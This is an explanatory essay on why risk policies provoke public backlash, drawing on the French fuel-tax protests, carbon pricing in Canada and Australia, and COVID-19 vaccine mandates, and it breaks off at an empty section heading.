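# Public backlash when risk policy runs ahead of public priorities

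## What counts as a backlash, and how often it happens

A policy backlash is a strong, fairly sudden negative reaction to a government measure. It goes beyond ordinary disagreement and threatens to weaken or reverse the measure. Researchers have studied backlash over civil rights, migration and gender equality, and much of the recent work concerns climate change. Backlash can occur over risk policy, which covers rules meant to reduce the chance or severity of a future harm, often by placing burdens on people now. If experts rank such a harm far higher than voters do, a government that follows the experts asks people to accept those burdens to prevent something they rarely think about.

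Some costly rules have provoked revolts, including the French fuel tax, the Dutch nitrogen limits and the COVID-19 vaccine mandates, while others have passed almost unnoticed. Governments that want to regulate the developers of the most capable AI systems cannot be sure which response to expect, because many people favour such rules but few consider AI as important as the economy or health care.

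### Support, priority and intensity

Opinion about a policy has several parts, and one can be high while another is low. Support is the share of people who say they favour the policy. Priority, also called salience, is how important people find the issue compared with others, for example when they vote. Intensity is how much a person cares about the issue, measured by what they will give up or do for it.

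Support for a rule and the priority voters give it can differ widely. Take an invented country of 1,000 voters, where 700 favour a rule and 300 oppose it. When pollsters ask everyone to name the most important issue facing the country, ten people name this one, so support is 70% and priority is 1%. Now suppose that 1% of the supporters and 10% of the opponents would change their vote over the rule. That is 7 supporters and 30 opponents, while the other 963 people vote on other grounds. If the governing party won the last election with 510 votes, including all 30 of those opponents and none of those 7 supporters, it now falls to 487 and loses office over a policy that most of the country likes. This is the worst case, since in practice many of the angry opponents would never have voted for the government. But with any 70–30 split, the rule can lose the party more votes than it wins once opponents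 are more than 7/3 times (about 2.3 times) as likely as supporters to switch over it.

Surveys are poor at measuring how strongly people care about an issue. Kenny, Geese and colleagues (2024), in *A framework for classifying climate change questions used in public opinion surveys*, reviewed more than 315 questionnaires and found that pollsters mostly measure salience by asking for the biggest problem facing the country, the world or the respondent's family. They warn that such answers may be "costless", because people can name climate change without saying what they would sacrifice for it. The answers therefore don't show what happens when climate action conflicts with another goal. An OECD working paper, *Taking the temperature on climate change and on just transition policies*, similarly reports that support for further climate action lags behind concern about climate change in the abstract.

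A policy runs ahead of public priorities when it asks people to bear costs to address a risk that they rank low. The majority may well favour it, as in the example above, whereas a government that pursues a policy the majority opposes is acting against a known verdict. But much of the support may consist of answers that were easy to give before the cost reached people, and a government can mistake those answers for permission. The timing of the cost therefore matters a great deal. *Reactions to policy action* (Patterson, Anisimova and colleagues, 2025) cites election research by Abou-Chadi and Kayser, which found that voters punish parties associated with long-run payoffs during economic downturns. Those voters may value the payoffs as much as before, but other things have become more urgent.

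### Competing definitions

In 2020, the political scientists Karen Alter and Michael Zürn proposed an influential definition with three necessary elements. Backlash politics must have a retrograde objective, meaning a wish to return to an earlier social condition, and extraordinary goals or tactics that break with the accepted ways of doing politics. It must also cross the threshold into mainstream public debate. A trade association that quietly lobbies for an exemption does not qualify, and neither does a fringe group unknown outside its own circle.

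*Backlash*, a paper on the analytical value of the concept, argues that Alter and Zürn's definition is hard to distinguish from older ideas of resistance, particularly norm contestation, or disputes over shared norms. The definition's requirement of a retrograde aim causes a more practical problem. Anisimova and Patterson (2025), in *Public responses to hard climate policies in OECD member countries*, found that backlash sometimes occurs because people think a policy is too weak. People who want a faster coal exit, for example, are not trying to restore the past, so Alter and Zürn's definition would exclude them.

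*Backlash to Climate Policy* (Patterson 2023) defines backlash as an abrupt and forceful negative reaction by a significant number of actors who want to reverse a policy, often by means that break established procedures and norms. This definition, which James Patterson's team at Utrecht University uses, does not include a wish to return to an earlier society. Patterson treats contested legitimacy as central, meaning disagreement over whether the policy deserves to be accepted as rightly made.

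Many authors use the word more loosely than either definition allows. *Climate policy backlash* (Patterson, Kaiser and colleagues, 2026) reviews the climate literature and finds four different explanations behind the same term. Different authors treat backlash as reactionary behaviour, as interest groups mobilising against a loss, as emancipatory action by people with a real grievance, or as nothing more than ordinary politics. The review warns against forcing a single interpretation on the concept, which is reasonable for a literature review but makes cases hard to count.

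The most useful distinction here is between mass backlash and counter-mobilization. In a mass backlash, large numbers of ordinary people change their opinions, protest or switch votes. Counter-mobilization is organised opposition by firms, interest groups, parties or donors, with or without widespread public anger. Patashnik (2023) covers both under one theory in *Countermobilization*, a book on American policymaking, and asks what gives opponents a reason, the capacity and an opening to organise. Patterson's team treats the mass public as central, even when elites bring its discontent into the open.

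Canada had a mix of the two. Its federal carbon price became law in 2018 with rebates to households. Conservative politicians led the opposition, and Ontario's government required petrol stations to display stickers that showed the cost of the carbon price but not the rebates. Three provinces challenged the law in court, while street protests caused little disruption. By 2023, however, polls showed that most Canadians wanted the price reduced or removed.

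The Canadian case also shows why Patterson and colleagues keep backlash separate from repeal. Despite opposition, the law was upheld by the Supreme Court in 2021 and survived two federal elections. The consumer charge fell to zero only in April 2025, when the new Liberal leader, Mark Carney, wanted to remove it as an election issue. The price on industry remained. If only repeal counted as backlash, Canada would have appeared to have none for seven years.

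### Backlash as a misfit

In a 2025 framework, Patterson and colleagues argue that backlash arises when people see a serious mismatch between what a policy demands and what those affected can accommodate. The mismatch can be economic, when the cost seems too high or unfairly shared, or comes in hard times. It can be cultural, when a measure clashes with political beliefs, threatens a group's identity or offends wider values. It can also be practical, when people find the new way of doing things unpleasant, impossible or at odds with other parts of their lives. Perception matters as much as fact, so an exaggerated cost can provoke backlash just as a real one can.

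In a small case with little money at stake, the Swedish government banned new wood stove installations, then lifted the ban after two years because people protested the loss of a tradition they valued.

Mexico's backlash was far larger. In 2014 the government introduced a deliberately modest carbon tax, about 3% of the fuel price, as part of a wider energy reform. It presented the tax as a climate measure because environmental protection was more popular than raising revenue. The tax met no major pushback for three years. Then, at the start of 2017, fuel prices jumped by 20% or more amid growing economic strain. The tax was only one cause, alongside the end of energy subsidies, the opening of the energy market and movements in world prices, but people could not tell these apart and blamed the whole package. Protesters blockaded roads and occupied petrol stations, in a country where over 40%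 of the population lived in poverty. The government's approval fell to 12%, and it abandoned the next scheduled increase.

Patterson and colleagues add three conditions that help discontent spread but do not cause it: low political trust, media coverage, and political opportunities such as an approaching election.

An obvious weakness of the framework is that almost any unpopular measure will show one or two of its nine possible sources of misfit. Its main cases (Canada, France and Mexico) all ended in backlash, so they cannot show how much misfit a policy can have without provoking one. The paper presents them as a test of plausibility and suggests comparing them with cases where no backlash occurred, such as Germany's coal exit. A commission with representatives of the affected interests recommended the exit in 2019, and parliament legislated in 2020 to end coal power by 2038, with compensation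 for regions and workers. Major public backlash has not followed, although Germans have fought bitterly over a heating law and the phase-out of combustion engines. Compensation and representation on the commission may have reduced the misfit, but one case cannot establish that.

### The selection problem and the base rate

The larger problem is that almost everyone studies revolts. Suppose a country adopts 100 policies, of which 40 impose visible costs. Four of those 40 provoke a revolt, and none of the other 60 do. A researcher who examines only the revolts will find visible costs every time and may conclude that visible costs cause revolts. Yet 36 of the 40 costly policies passed quietly, so the chance of a revolt was one in ten. Public memory has the same bias, because a revolt fills the news for months and an uneventful policy gets little coverage. Patashnik's book has a chapter titled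 "Where's the Backlash?" on episodes such as the dispute with the air traffic controllers and the savings and loan crisis.

Anisimova and Patterson tried to measure how often climate policy provokes backlash, a figure that had been missing. They took 50 national packages of "hard" policy, meaning regulation, pricing and phase-outs, from 21 OECD member countries between 2009 and 2022. For each package, they searched newspapers for signs of public disapproval and mobilization, and classified the response as support, acceptance, non-acceptance or backlash. *Contestation uncovered*, their earlier conference paper, describes the sources as politically centrist newspapers read over several years. Contention after adoption was uncommon, and backlash was rarer still. The cases clustered in the later half of the period, and most of the contention concerned carbon taxes or prices.

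Even so, Anisimova and Patterson found no clear link between public contention and the type of instrument, whether it was introduced gradually, the country or the timing. These findings are compatible if most disputes are over carbon prices but many carbon prices cause no dispute. Anisimova and Patterson conclude that politicians should not assume the public will reject hard climate policy. In Utrecht University's *From pushback to progress*, Anisimova adds that backlash can have a disproportionate impact when it happens.

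The result deserves some weight because it rests on a systematic sample, and the OECD working paper also found no evidence of systematic pushback against ambitious climate policy. But the result probably understates the risk of backlash. Newspapers report marches more readily than they report voters quietly changing party. More seriously, the sample contains only policies that governments adopted, so it excludes the American emissions trading scheme that collapsed in 2010 under intense opposition. Politicians who expect a revolt often drop or weaken a measure beforehand, so the adopted policies are the ones that somebody judged politically survivable. We therefore cannot infer from their rate of backlash what would happen if governments enacted everything that experts recommend.

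The count also depends on definitions. The Utrecht article cites the German coal phase-out as a case of backlash against a policy people found too weak, whereas the 2025 framework treats it as a case without major backlash. Because there are few cases, a handful of such classifications could change the rate noticeably. Differences in definition and scope also help explain why Patashnik describes backlash as pervasive in nearly every area of American policymaking. He includes mobilisation by organised elites and covers many subjects in one polarised country, while the Utrecht study looks for mass public reactions to national climate packages.

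A second comparison by Anisimova and Patterson, also from 2025, examines what separates the contested policies from the others across 27 national cases. It uses fuzzy-set qualitative comparative analysis, in which researchers score how far each case meets a condition, such as the policy appearing unfair, and then look for combinations of conditions that regularly accompany the outcome. The Utrecht team, which calls itself the BACKLASH project (2026), reports that demandingness and unfairness are crucial, while other conditions vary with the situation. Climate Matters' *What causes political backlash against climate action?*, a University of Hamburg blog post, reports that the combination of the two matters most. Political polarisation and a lack of concern about climate change in parts of the population add to the conflict.

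On this account, a demanding policy can survive if people think the burden is fairly shared, which would fit the German coal exit. But twenty-seven cases are too few to generalise from firmly, and the reasoning may be circular. The researchers coded their cases partly from media reports and political speeches, and opponents who are already angry will call a policy unfair. The comparison is therefore better evidence of which complaints accompany serious conflict than of which complaints came before it.

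## Visible costs and perceived unfairness: the French fuel tax

In 2018, complaints about the French fuel tax appeared in petitions, polls and parliamentary questions weeks before anyone blocked a road. The protesters called themselves the yellow vests (*gilets jaunes*), after the high-visibility vests that French drivers must keep in their cars. The government gave up its planned tax increase within three weeks of their first national protest.

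### How a weekly cost becomes a grievance

Drivers see the price of fuel on petrol station signs and at the pump, and they pay it every week or two. A tax on industry might cost the same household as much over a year, but it would be spread across small increases in the price of many goods, without appearing on any receipt.

People tolerate a visible cost more easily if they can avoid it, and many French drivers couldn't avoid the fuel tax. The polling company Ifop (2018) found that dependence on the car rises by almost 20 points, to 68%, only 10 km from a city centre, and reaches 77% among people who live more than 60 km from a large city. Drivers in these areas were also more likely to own diesels, and might not have been able to afford a new car even with a government subsidy.

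Most of the rise in diesel prices between 30 March and 13 October 2018 came from the oil market. Diesel rose by 15 cents a litre, to a record €1.53, and tax made up only 2.5 cents of that, according to a government answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament. The year's main tax increase had come earlier, in January. Drivers look for someone to blame when prices rise, and they could petition the government but not the oil market. The government set the tax and had announced further increases.

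Drivers could also see that others were paying less. *La composante carbone en France* (Rogissart, Postic and Grimault, 2018), a briefing published by the climate institute I4CE a month before the protests, explains the French carbon tax's unusual design. The Constitutional Council had struck down two earlier versions because their many exemptions broke the principle of equality before taxation. Parliament therefore built the carbon price into the existing fuel duties, which exist to raise revenue, and this allowed the exemptions to stand. Hauliers, farmers and taxi drivers got part of the duty back, and airlines paid none. Under the rules then in force, the hauliers' refund would have grown from 27% of the duty to 45% by 2022, shielding them from the increases that motorists faced.

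The same design made it impossible to trace where the carbon revenue went. The briefing put the extra revenue from the 2018 fuel duty increases at €3.7 billion. Funding for the two measures that the government presented as compensation, a bonus for replacing old cars and an energy voucher for poorer households, grew by €181 million, or about 5 cents for every extra euro collected.

The economist Thomas Douenne later estimated that the tax increases of 2016 to 2018 took 2.6 times as large a share of income from the poorest tenth of households as from the richest tenth. Over the same years, the government cut taxes on labour and capital, and most of the gains went to people with high incomes. So the yellow vests had good reason to think the burden was unfair, even if they were wrong about particular sums.

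### From the tax schedule to the retreat

France introduced its carbon price in 2014 at €7 per tonne of carbon dioxide. The early increases caused little trouble, probably because they were invisible. Rogissart and colleagues report that the increases added €83 a year to the average household's energy bill between 2013 and 2016, while falling market prices reduced it by €450.

Emmanuel Macron won the presidency in May 2017, and his first budget made the planned increases in the carbon tax steeper. LégiFiscal, a French tax-law site, lists rates per tonne of CO2 of €30.50 in 2017, €44.60 in 2018 and €55 in 2019, rising to €86.20 in 2022. The government was also raising the duty on diesel to match that on petrol. LégiFiscal reports that together these changes added 7.6 cents to a litre of diesel and 3.9 cents to a litre of petrol in 2018. Further increases of 6.5 cents for diesel and 2.9 cents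 for petrol were due on 1 January 2019.

Two other decisions shaped how people received these figures. The government ended the general wealth tax, which DW's *A timeline of France's 'yellow vest' protests* lists among the policies that had already made Macron unpopular. On 1 July 2018 it also lowered the speed limit on about 390,000 km of secondary roads from 90 to 80 km/h, a change Macron's manifesto had not mentioned. Several thousand people, many of them motorcyclists, had demonstrated against the plan in January.

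*The origins of the gilets jaunes movement* (Boyer, Delemotte and colleagues, 2020) gives the main dates. On 29 May a motorist, Priscillia Ludosky, launched an online petition for lower fuel prices. It took off only in October, when it gained 226,000 signatures in ten days (Ifop, 2019). On 10 October two other citizens called on Facebook for a national blockade. At the end of the month an opposition deputy, Charles de Courson, asked the government to suspend the January increase, citing a poll in which 72% of the French said their purchasing power had fallen since the election. The environment minister, François de Rugy, refused, saying the government had designed the tax to produce a deep change that was already under way (Assemblée nationale, *fiscalité des carburants*, 2018).

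Organisers had announced 788 blockades, many at roundabouts, for the first day of action on 17 November, and about 300,000 people took part. Turnout fell to about 136,000 on 1 December, but the rioting in Paris that day was the worst in decades. The prime minister, Édouard Philippe, suspended the fuel tax increase for six months on 4 December. DW's *French government scraps fuel tax hike* (2018) reports that the government dropped the increase from the 2019 budget a day later. Some polls at the time put support for the protesters at 70%.

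By then the protesters wanted more. One of their better-known figures, Jacline Mouraud, said the retreat came "much too late" and urged them to press for a higher minimum wage. On 10 December Macron announced a package worth about €10 billion, more than the roughly €8 billion that Rogissart and colleagues had expected the carbon price to raise in all of 2018. It included a rise in the minimum wage, tax-free overtime and tax relief for pensioners on low incomes. Macron refused to restore the wealth tax, and about 50,000 people protested on 5 January. The protests faded only in late spring, after a national round of town-hall debates. Macron later set up a citizens' convention on climate. The carbon price stayed at €44.60.

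Boyer and colleagues looked for the causes of the movement by comparing the planned blockades and more than 1,500 Facebook groups with local conditions. Areas where the lower speed limit covered more kilometres of road per square kilometre had more Facebook members and, in most of their calculations, more blockades. Areas with long commutes also had more Facebook members. They treat the link with the speed limit as their most striking result, but it disappears when protest is counted per inhabitant instead of per square kilometre. The link between long commutes and Facebook membership remains, which fits a revolt of people who depend on their cars.

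### One commuter's bill

A commuter who lives 30 km from work and drives there and back 220 days a year covers 13,200 km. If other trips bring the total to 20,000 km, a diesel car that uses 6.5 litres per 100 km, about the French median, burns 1,300 litres a year.

| Change in the price of diesel | Cents per litre | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Tax increase of January 2018 | 7.6 | €98.80 |
| Tax increase planned for January 2019 | 6.5 | €84.50 |
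| Both tax increases | 14.1 | €183.30 |
| Rise at the pump, March to October 2018 | 15.0 | €195.00 |

The planned increase that set off the protests would have added €3.25 to a 50-litre tank, which on its own seems too small to bring 300,000 people onto the roads. But drivers saw only the total price, which also included the January increase and a much larger rise in the market price. De Courson also combined these increases when he told parliament that a family with two cars, each driven 20,000 km a year, faced €624 in extra costs. At the commuter's rate of consumption, that is 24 cents a litre, far more than both tax increases together, so his figure must include the rise in the price of oil.

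### Most would have gained and few approved

Economists have long proposed a "tax and dividend" to remedy the unfairness. The government charges for carbon and returns all the revenue in equal amounts to every adult. Richer households burn more fuel, so they pay more than they get back, while most poorer households gain money.

Douenne and Fabre (2022), in *Yellow Vests, Pessimistic Beliefs, and Carbon Tax Aversion*, surveyed 3,002 people in France in February and March 2019, during the Yellow Vest protests, using quotas for sex, age, education, occupation, region and size of town. They asked about a plan that would pay each adult €110 a year and raise the carbon price by €50 a tonne, adding 11 cents to a litre of petrol and 13 cents to a litre of diesel. From official household surveys, they calculated that about 70% of households would gain money. Only 10% of respondents approved of the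 plan, while 70% rejected it and the rest gave no opinion.

The 2020 working paper *Yellow Vests, Carbon Tax Aversion, and Biased Beliefs* found that only 14% of respondents thought their own household would gain from the plan. The average respondent expected to lose €89 a year after adjustment for household size, but the average household would gain €24. Only about one in five thought the poorest households would benefit, although the plan favoured them, and only 17% thought it would reduce pollution and fight climate change.

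People who dislike a tax may also convince themselves that it will hurt them, so a correlation between belief and approval would be weak evidence that the belief affects approval. Douenne and Fabre therefore used random assignment to vary what people believed. They showed each respondent a second version of the plan, which paid the dividend only to adults in the bottom 20%, 30%, 40% or 50% of incomes. Someone at the 35th percentile was equally likely to see the 30% version, which excluded them, or the 40% version, which paid them €270 a year. The people who saw each version differed only by chance, so any difference in acceptance had to come from what they expected to gain or lose.

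Dividing the change in acceptance by the change in belief gives the effect of the belief. Suppose that eligibility for the dividend raises the share of people who expect not to lose by 20 points, and raises acceptance by 10 points. Then expecting not to lose raises acceptance by 10/20, or 50 points, among the people whose minds the draw changed. Douenne and Fabre's actual estimate was also about 50 points. They got a similar figure by sending each household a personal forecast and comparing households just above and just below the break-even point, where a difference of a few euros determined whether the forecast was a gain or a loss.

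To estimate the effect of believing the policy works, the researchers showed a random half of the sample a statement that scientists agree a carbon tax reduces pollution. The estimated effect was about 40 points, but it is less secure because the statement moved beliefs by only about 5 points. On average, the information did not change beliefs about fairness to the poor, so the estimate of 27 points for that belief rests on ordinary statistical controls and could partly reflect other differences between people.

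Douenne and Fabre calculate that approval would reach about 90% if everyone believed the plan was effective and fair to the poor, and everyone who would gain from it knew they would. This estimate extrapolates far from an experiment that changed few minds. Respondents were told that their personal forecast was right in five cases out of six. Yet only 12% of those who had expected to lose accepted a forecast that they would gain, while 82% of those who had expected to gain accepted a forecast that they would lose.

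Some of the doubters may have known their own finances better than the forecasters did. But in their *Online Appendix*, Douenne and Fabre looked separately at households with large predicted gains or losses, for whom the forecast was almost certainly right. Only 11% of the pessimists in this group who were told they would gain changed their minds. A better explanation is motivated reasoning, in which people judge evidence by whether it suits a view they already hold. Participants in the movement corrected their mistakes less often than its opponents did. Education was linked to better correction only among people who had approved of the tax from the start. Distrust probably played a part as well, since the survey described the plan as something the government was studying. The published article leaves open distrust, uncertainty and motivated reasoning as explanations.

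Some of the pessimism was justified. By the working paper's calculation, the tax would cut French emissions by about 0.8%, so it was reasonable to doubt that it would do much about climate change. The commuter from the example, living alone, would pay €169 more for diesel and get €110 back, losing €59 before any change in driving or heating. A couple sharing the same car would gain €51. Douenne found that even with equal payments, a quarter of the poorest tenth of households would lose more than €32 a year, because they live far from town or heat with oil. France's Economic Analysis Council proposed paying larger dividends to poorer households and none to the richest. According to BSI Economics' *French opinions on climate policies*, that would leave only 14% of the poorer half of the population worse off.

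In a later summary of their work, Douenne and Fabre note that about half of the French accepted an unspecified increase in the carbon tax before and after the protests. The 10% approval was lower partly because people were angry that winter and partly because the question gave a price per litre.

### Returning the money in Canada and Australia

France never paid its citizens a carbon dividend, so the survey can only suggest how people would respond to one. Canada did, through rebates that came with its consumer carbon charge from 2019. Logg-Scarvell (2025), in *Backlash Against Carbon Pricing in Australia and Canada*, reports that officials kept changing how they paid the rebates so that people would notice them. They still failed to persuade the public, and the government dropped the charge in 2025.

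The timing of the payments may be part of the reason. Under the French proposal, the commuter would be reminded of the tax every fortnight, paying an extra €6.50 at each of 26 fill-ups a year, while the €110 would appear on a bank statement among other deposits. *Key predictors for climate policy support and political mobilization* (2023) cites a 2022 paper by Mildenberger, Lachapelle and colleagues with a similar conclusion in its title: *Limited impacts of carbon tax rebate programmes on public support for carbon pricing*.

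Australia compensated people less openly. Its carbon price began in 2012, and the Labor government cut income taxes, helped vulnerable households with energy bills and gave industry generous support. But it never clearly tied these benefits to the carbon revenue, and critics said industry received too much. The conservative opposition won the 2013 election and repealed the price the following year.

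Canada's consumer charge lasted six years and Australia's price lasted two. Logg-Scarvell attributes the difference partly to Canada's clearer communication and partly to its separate pricing scheme for industry, which many large companies came to accept. Rebates may help a visible tax last longer, but two countries with different constitutions and party systems are weak evidence for that. Neither case suggests that returning the money is enough to make such a tax popular.

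### Party leaders or household costs

Another explanation is that party leaders brought about these two reversals and that household costs had little to do with them. Logg-Scarvell leans towards this view. In both countries, conservative leaders attacked the policy early with much the same slogan, "axe the tax". Tony Abbott, the Australian opposition leader, claimed that the price would wipe the steel town of Whyalla off the map, and an ally warned of a $100 leg of lamb. Logg-Scarvell argues that such campaigns often came before wider public opposition and sometimes set it off.

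The timing of the protests gives this some support. Thousands of Australians rallied against the carbon price outside parliament on 22 August 2011, almost a year before it took effect. In Canada, a convoy inspired by the yellow vests formed in late 2018, before the consumer charge began, though its participants were also angry about delayed oil pipelines and immigration.

Later events in Canada fit the cost explanation better. Protests clustered around the annual increases, especially in 2023 and 2024, when the cost of living was a major worry. Protesters held up traffic on highways and at the border, according to Logg-Scarvell, although Patterson and colleagues describe the disruption as slight. Leaders also focused on fuel and grocery bills, presumably because they expected voters to care about them. Logg-Scarvell accepts that the public's fears were genuine even where politicians stoked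 them.

France is the hardest case for the view that political parties drive the backlash. The yellow vests blocked roads over a cost they were already paying, without any party telling them to. Parties and unions were slow to join, and the government struggled to find anyone to negotiate with because the movement had no leaders. In Australia and Canada, the opposition made repealing the carbon tax a central promise, and without that the discontent might well have gone no further than complaints about fuel prices.

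## Compulsion and trust: COVID-19 vaccine mandates

In July 2021 Emmanuel Macron announced that people in France would soon need a health pass to enter cafés, hospitals and long-distance trains. The pass showed that its holder had been vaccinated against COVID-19, had recently tested negative or had recovered from the virus. More than 200,000 people marched against it on several Saturdays that summer. Macron had given way on the fuel tax within three weeks, but he kept the pass, and millions of people went for a first dose.

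The vaccine was free, so the protesters mainly objected to compulsion. Some governments adopted outright mandates, under which people who refused the vaccine could lose their job or pay a fine. Others, like France, relied on certificates that controlled entry to public places. *More Convergence on Coercion*, a 2026 article on vaccine policy, argues that certificates were often more coercive than a nudge, because many governments would not accept a negative test instead, or stopped accepting one. People who refused the vaccine then had to give up the activities that required a certificate.

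At first the public ranked the risk of COVID-19 as high as the experts did. In April 2020, 45% of Americans told Gallup that the coronavirus was the country's most important problem. By the summer of 2022 only a few percent did. Most people had by then had the vaccine, the virus or both, and the Omicron variant, which spread from late 2021, usually caused milder illness. Omicron also infected many vaccinated people, which weakened the argument that refusing the vaccine endangered others. Yet New York City required its own workers to be vaccinated until February 2023, and the United States required the same of most foreign air travellers until that May. An unchanged rule can fall out of step with public priorities if nobody repeals it as concern fades.

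### What the rules did for vaccination

Vaccination was rising everywhere in 2021, so measuring the effect of the rules means estimating how far it would have risen without them. The demographers Melinda Mills and Tobias Rüttenauer compared six countries that introduced certificates with 19 that did not. For each of the six, they built a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of the other countries that resembled it before certificates were introduced, and counted the doses above what that mix would predict. The University of Oxford's *COVID-19 certificates may boost vaccine uptake in countries with below average coverage* (2021) reports large gains in four countries, no significant gain in Germany or Denmark, and the strongest response among young people.

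The economist Alexander Karaivanov and colleagues (2022) studied Canada, France, Italy and Germany. In Canada they compared provinces that had announced a mandate with provinces that had not yet done so, according to a University of Tokyo press release. Zhu, Serhan and colleagues (2023) include these estimates in their review of 16 studies, *The barriers, facilitators and association of vaccine certificates on COVID-19 vaccine uptake*. *The effect of COVID certificates on vaccine uptake* provides further estimates for three countries to the end of 2021.

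| Country | Extra doses per million people (Mills and Rüttenauer) | Extra first-dose coverage, in points (Karaivanov and colleagues) | Extra first-dose coverage, in points (*The effect of COVID certificates on vaccine uptake*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 127,823 | 8 | 13.0 |
| Italy | 66,382 | 12 | 9.7 |
| Israel | 243,151 | – | – |
| Switzerland | 64,952 | – | – |
| Germany | no significant change | 4.7 | 6.2 |
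| Denmark | no significant change | – | – |
| Canada | – | up to 5 | – |

The columns measure different things. Mills and Rüttenauer counted all doses, including second ones, from 20 days before a certificate took effect to 40 days after. That short window may explain their result for Germany, where the third set of estimates becomes significant only from late November 2021, when the government extended certificates to workplaces. The margins of error are also wide, and Karaivanov and colleagues' figure for Italy could be from 5 to 15 points.

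Much of the rise in vaccination came before anyone had to show a pass. In figures that Zhu and colleagues reproduce from Mills and Rüttenauer, about 44% of the extra doses in France and 63% of those in Italy were given in the 20 days before the rule began. Hitoshi Shigeoka, one of Karaivanov's co-authors, said the effect of the announcement alone had surprised the team. Many of the people who responded this early had probably been putting the vaccine off and had no firm objection to it.

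Mandates did less where most people were already vaccinated or could get around the rules. Pharmacy Times' *US vaccine mandates during COVID-19 did not raise vaccination rates* reports on a comparison of nine American cities that required vaccination for indoor venues. The researchers found no consistent rise in first doses or fall in cases or deaths. Vaccination rates were already high when most of these cities acted. Mercatus Center's *Indoor Vaccine Mandates in US Cities, Vaccination Behavior, and COVID-19 Outcomes* adds that people can visit a neighbouring city more easily than a neighbouring country, and that New York City fired 1,430 of its workers for refusing the vaccine. State mandates for American health workers did somewhat better. *State COVID-19 Vaccine Mandates and Uptake Among Health Care Workers* links them to a rise in vaccination of 3 to 6 percentage points, from about 85%.

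*Do COVID-19 Vaccination Policies Backfire?* (Fayaz-Farkhad and Jung, 2023) reviewed the research available by October 2022 and found little sign that mandates or certificates reduced vaccination overall. It also found that such rules seldom swayed strongly hesitant people and that some worked only briefly. The main exception in Zhu's review is Russia, where vaccination slowed in the two periods when the authorities introduced digital certificates, which many people distrusted.

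### Complying without agreeing

These gains in uptake don't show how compulsion affected goodwill, since people can obey a rule and resent it. For *Overcoming COVID-19 vaccination resistance when alternative policies affect the dynamics of conformism* (2021), the economists Katrin Schmelz and Samuel Bowles asked 2,653 Germans the same questions in the spring and autumn of 2020, before any vaccine was available. The share who fully agreed to be vaccinated if the government made it compulsory fell from 44% in spring to 28% in autumn, although daily infections had risen fifteenfold. Agreement to voluntary vaccination barely changed, so the respondents had not turned against the vaccine itself.

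Schmelz and Bowles call the loss of willingness "crowding out" and suggest three ways it can happen. Some people dislike control and resist whatever others force on them. Others would have got the vaccine to protect their neighbours, but a legal order lets them stop thinking of it as a moral choice. In the survey, more altruistic people were more willing to get a voluntary vaccine but no more willing to get a compulsory one. Compulsion can also damage trust, because people may infer that the authorities expect refusal, perhaps with good reason.

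Their model also includes the influence of other people. The more people have had the vaccine, the more others want it, but this effect is weaker under compulsion because accepting a required injection reveals little about what a person thinks of it. An invented example shows how much compulsion could reduce willing vaccination. Suppose that under a voluntary policy 40% of people want the vaccine at first, and every 10 points of coverage lead another 5% of the population to want it. Vaccination then spreads until it reaches 80%, since 40 plus half of 80 is 80. Suppose that under compulsion only 30% want it at first, and every 10 points lead another 4% to want it. Willing vaccination then stops at 50%, since 30 plus four-tenths of 50 is 50. A government that needs 70% would reach its target with a voluntary policy, but under a mandate it would have to force the last 20% of the population.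 If the voluntary figures were as low as the compulsory ones, voluntary vaccination would also stop at 50%, and the government would need compulsion to reach its target.

Schmelz and Bowles did not estimate which of these situations Germany was in. Their respondents were reacting to a hypothetical order, at a time when the government had promised to keep vaccination voluntary. The questions measured whether people felt comfortable having the vaccine, not whether they would comply. The results are therefore compatible with the rise in uptake under certificates, and suggest that some people who complied did so unwillingly.

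Their next survey suggests that timing matters a lot. Schmelz and Bowles (2022), in *Opposition to voluntary and mandated COVID-19 vaccination as a dynamic process*, surveyed 2,018 people in three rounds, the last in May 2021. Only 3.3% opposed voluntary vaccination every time, while 16.5% opposed compulsory vaccination every time. Three-quarters of the second group had been willing to have a voluntary vaccine in at least one round, so an early mandate might have hardened opposition that would otherwise have passed. By late July, 73% of German adults had had a first dose. A mandate would have turned roughly as many of the people still undecided in favour as against, so by then compulsion would have lost little goodwill among the unvaccinated. Schmelz and Bowles worried more that people who had been vaccinated early might now resent being ordered to have further doses.

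Schmelz and Bowles have since written, in *An empirically based dynamic approach to sustainable climate policy design* (2026), that resentment of mask and vaccine mandates appears to have spread into hostility towards health professionals, governments and the whole of science. Their survey of 3,306 Germans did not test this. It did show that compulsion need not reduce willingness, since people convinced that masks worked agreed more strongly, on average, to wear one when the rule was compulsory.

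### The argument over boosters and flu vaccines

If mandates reduce goodwill, people who faced one should be less likely to accept later vaccines that are voluntary. A small survey of Aboriginal women in Western Australia, reported in *Using Aboriginal participatory action research within a mixed methods study*, gives some support for this. Among those surveyed, 48% said the state's workplace mandate had strongly influenced them to have the vaccine, and 52% intended to have no further doses beyond those required. But the survey had no comparison group, and many people who never faced a mandate also stopped after their first doses.

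The communication researchers Stephen Rains and Adam Richards (2024) tried to make that comparison across American states. *COVID vaccine mandates may have had unintended consequences, researchers say*, from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, describes their method. They took the 19 states that had imposed a COVID-19 vaccine mandate on groups such as state employees and compared vaccination in the two months before and after. They found no significant change, though they had too little data to detect a small one. The mandate states had lower uptake of COVID-19 boosters and of flu vaccines for adults and children than the 22 states that had outlawed such mandates.

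The second result depends on one statistical choice by Rains and Richards, who compared states with the same COVID-19 vaccination rate to allow for differences in attitudes. Suppose two states have each vaccinated 70% of their people, one with a mandate and the other without. If the mandate worked, some people in that state got vaccinated only because they had to, so its population is more reluctant than the other state's. Its people will then probably take fewer boosters, even if the mandate changed nobody's attitude. Statisticians call this collider bias.

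In *US states that mandated COVID-19 vaccination see higher, not lower, take-up*, Fitzgerald (2024) repeated Rains and Richards's calculation without the vaccination rate, changing nothing else. All three results reversed, and the mandate states had significantly higher uptake of boosters and flu vaccines. Rains and Richards replied with new estimates that also accounted for earlier flu vaccination and for attitudes to mandates in January 2021, and their original result held. But these estimates still included the vaccination rate. When Fitzgerald (2024) removed it in *Response to "Reply to Fitzgerald"*, the results reversed again.

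Fitzgerald does not conclude that mandates raised later uptake, since states that impose mandates differ in many other ways from states that ban them. Rains and Richards' design has a further problem because the mandates they studied covered only some workers, while the booster and flu figures cover everyone in the state. Their paper therefore gives almost no reason to think that mandates put people off other vaccines. The German surveys are still better evidence of lost goodwill, though they measure what people said and not what they did later.

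### Austria and Canada

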